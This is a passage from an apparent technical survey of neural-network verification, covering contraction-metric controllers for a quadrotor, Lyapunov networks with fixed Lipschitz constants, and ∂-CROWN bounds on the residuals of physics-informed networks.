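| State variables | 2 | 10 |
| Controller, hidden layers | 2 of 16 neurons | 2 of 32 neurons |
| Metric, hidden layers | 2 of 32 neurons | 2 of 32 neurons |
| Bounds | Intervals | Linear bounds |
| Pieces of the region | 256 | 100 |
| Training time | Not reported | 644 s |

The quadrotor's region covers positions up to 10 metres from the origin in each direction, speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis, and roll and pitch angles up to 22.5 degrees. Harapanahalli and colleagues split only the roll and pitch ranges, each into 10 parts. Splitting all ten ranges this way would create 10 billion boxes. Positions and velocities enter the equations of motion only linearly, which is probably why their ranges didn't need splitting.

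The proved rate is c = 0.1, so the distance between trajectories, measured with the metric, halves about every 7 seconds. The metric's eigenvalues lie between 1 and 50, so the ordinary distance can grow at first, by a factor of up to about 7.

The controller can follow any planned path that the quadrotor can physically fly. At each moment, it evaluates the network at the actual and planned states and adds the difference between the two outputs to the planned control. The proof requires that the metric not change in the directions that the controls act on directly. The quadrotor meets this requirement because its metric depends only on positions and velocities.

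Neither contraction paper proves that trajectories stay in the verified region. Some simulated quadrotor trajectories left it, although they later returned to the planned path. The quadrotor proof also places no limit on the control inputs, whereas a real drone can change its thrust and angles only at a limited rate. The two methods were tested on different systems, so the results do not show how much each change contributed.

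### Bounds on higher derivatives

Wei and colleagues train neural networks as Lyapunov functions, which prove stability by decreasing along every trajectory until the system is at or near its target state. They fix each network's Lipschitz constant in advance and use it to derive global bounds on the network's second and third derivatives, so they don't have to compute a new Jacobian enclosure for every region.

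If the second derivatives have norm at most H, the gradient changes by at most Hρ within a distance ρ of a region's centre. One gradient evaluation therefore gives bounds for the whole region, which tighten as branch and bound makes the regions smaller. Fixing the Lipschitz constant restricts which functions the network can represent, but this matters less for a Lyapunov function, which remains valid when multiplied by any positive constant. Wei and colleagues tested the approach in simulation on six systems, including a cart with a pole, a two-dimensional quadrotor and a robot arm.

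Networks that solve differential equations also need bounds on higher derivatives. A physics-informed neural network learns a function whose derivatives should satisfy a given equation. In the heat equation, for example, the derivative of temperature with respect to time should equal a constant multiple of its second derivative with respect to position, and that constant can be scaled to one. The residual is the difference between the two sides. Training reduces the residual at sampled points but does not guarantee that it is small between them.

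*Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023) introduces ∂-CROWN, which bounds the residual of a differential equation over a whole region. It first computes linear bounds on the network's first and second derivatives, then combines them according to the equation. It carries some bounds forward through the layers, so the computation needed to bound the derivatives grows linearly with the number of layers, rather than quadratically as it would with full back-substitution each time.

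A network's distance from the true solution depends on the residual, the equation, and how closely the network matches the initial and boundary conditions, so bounding the residual does not directly bound that distance. In an unstable equation such as u′ = 10u, a residual of 0.001 can produce an error of about 2 by time 1, even if the starting value is exact.
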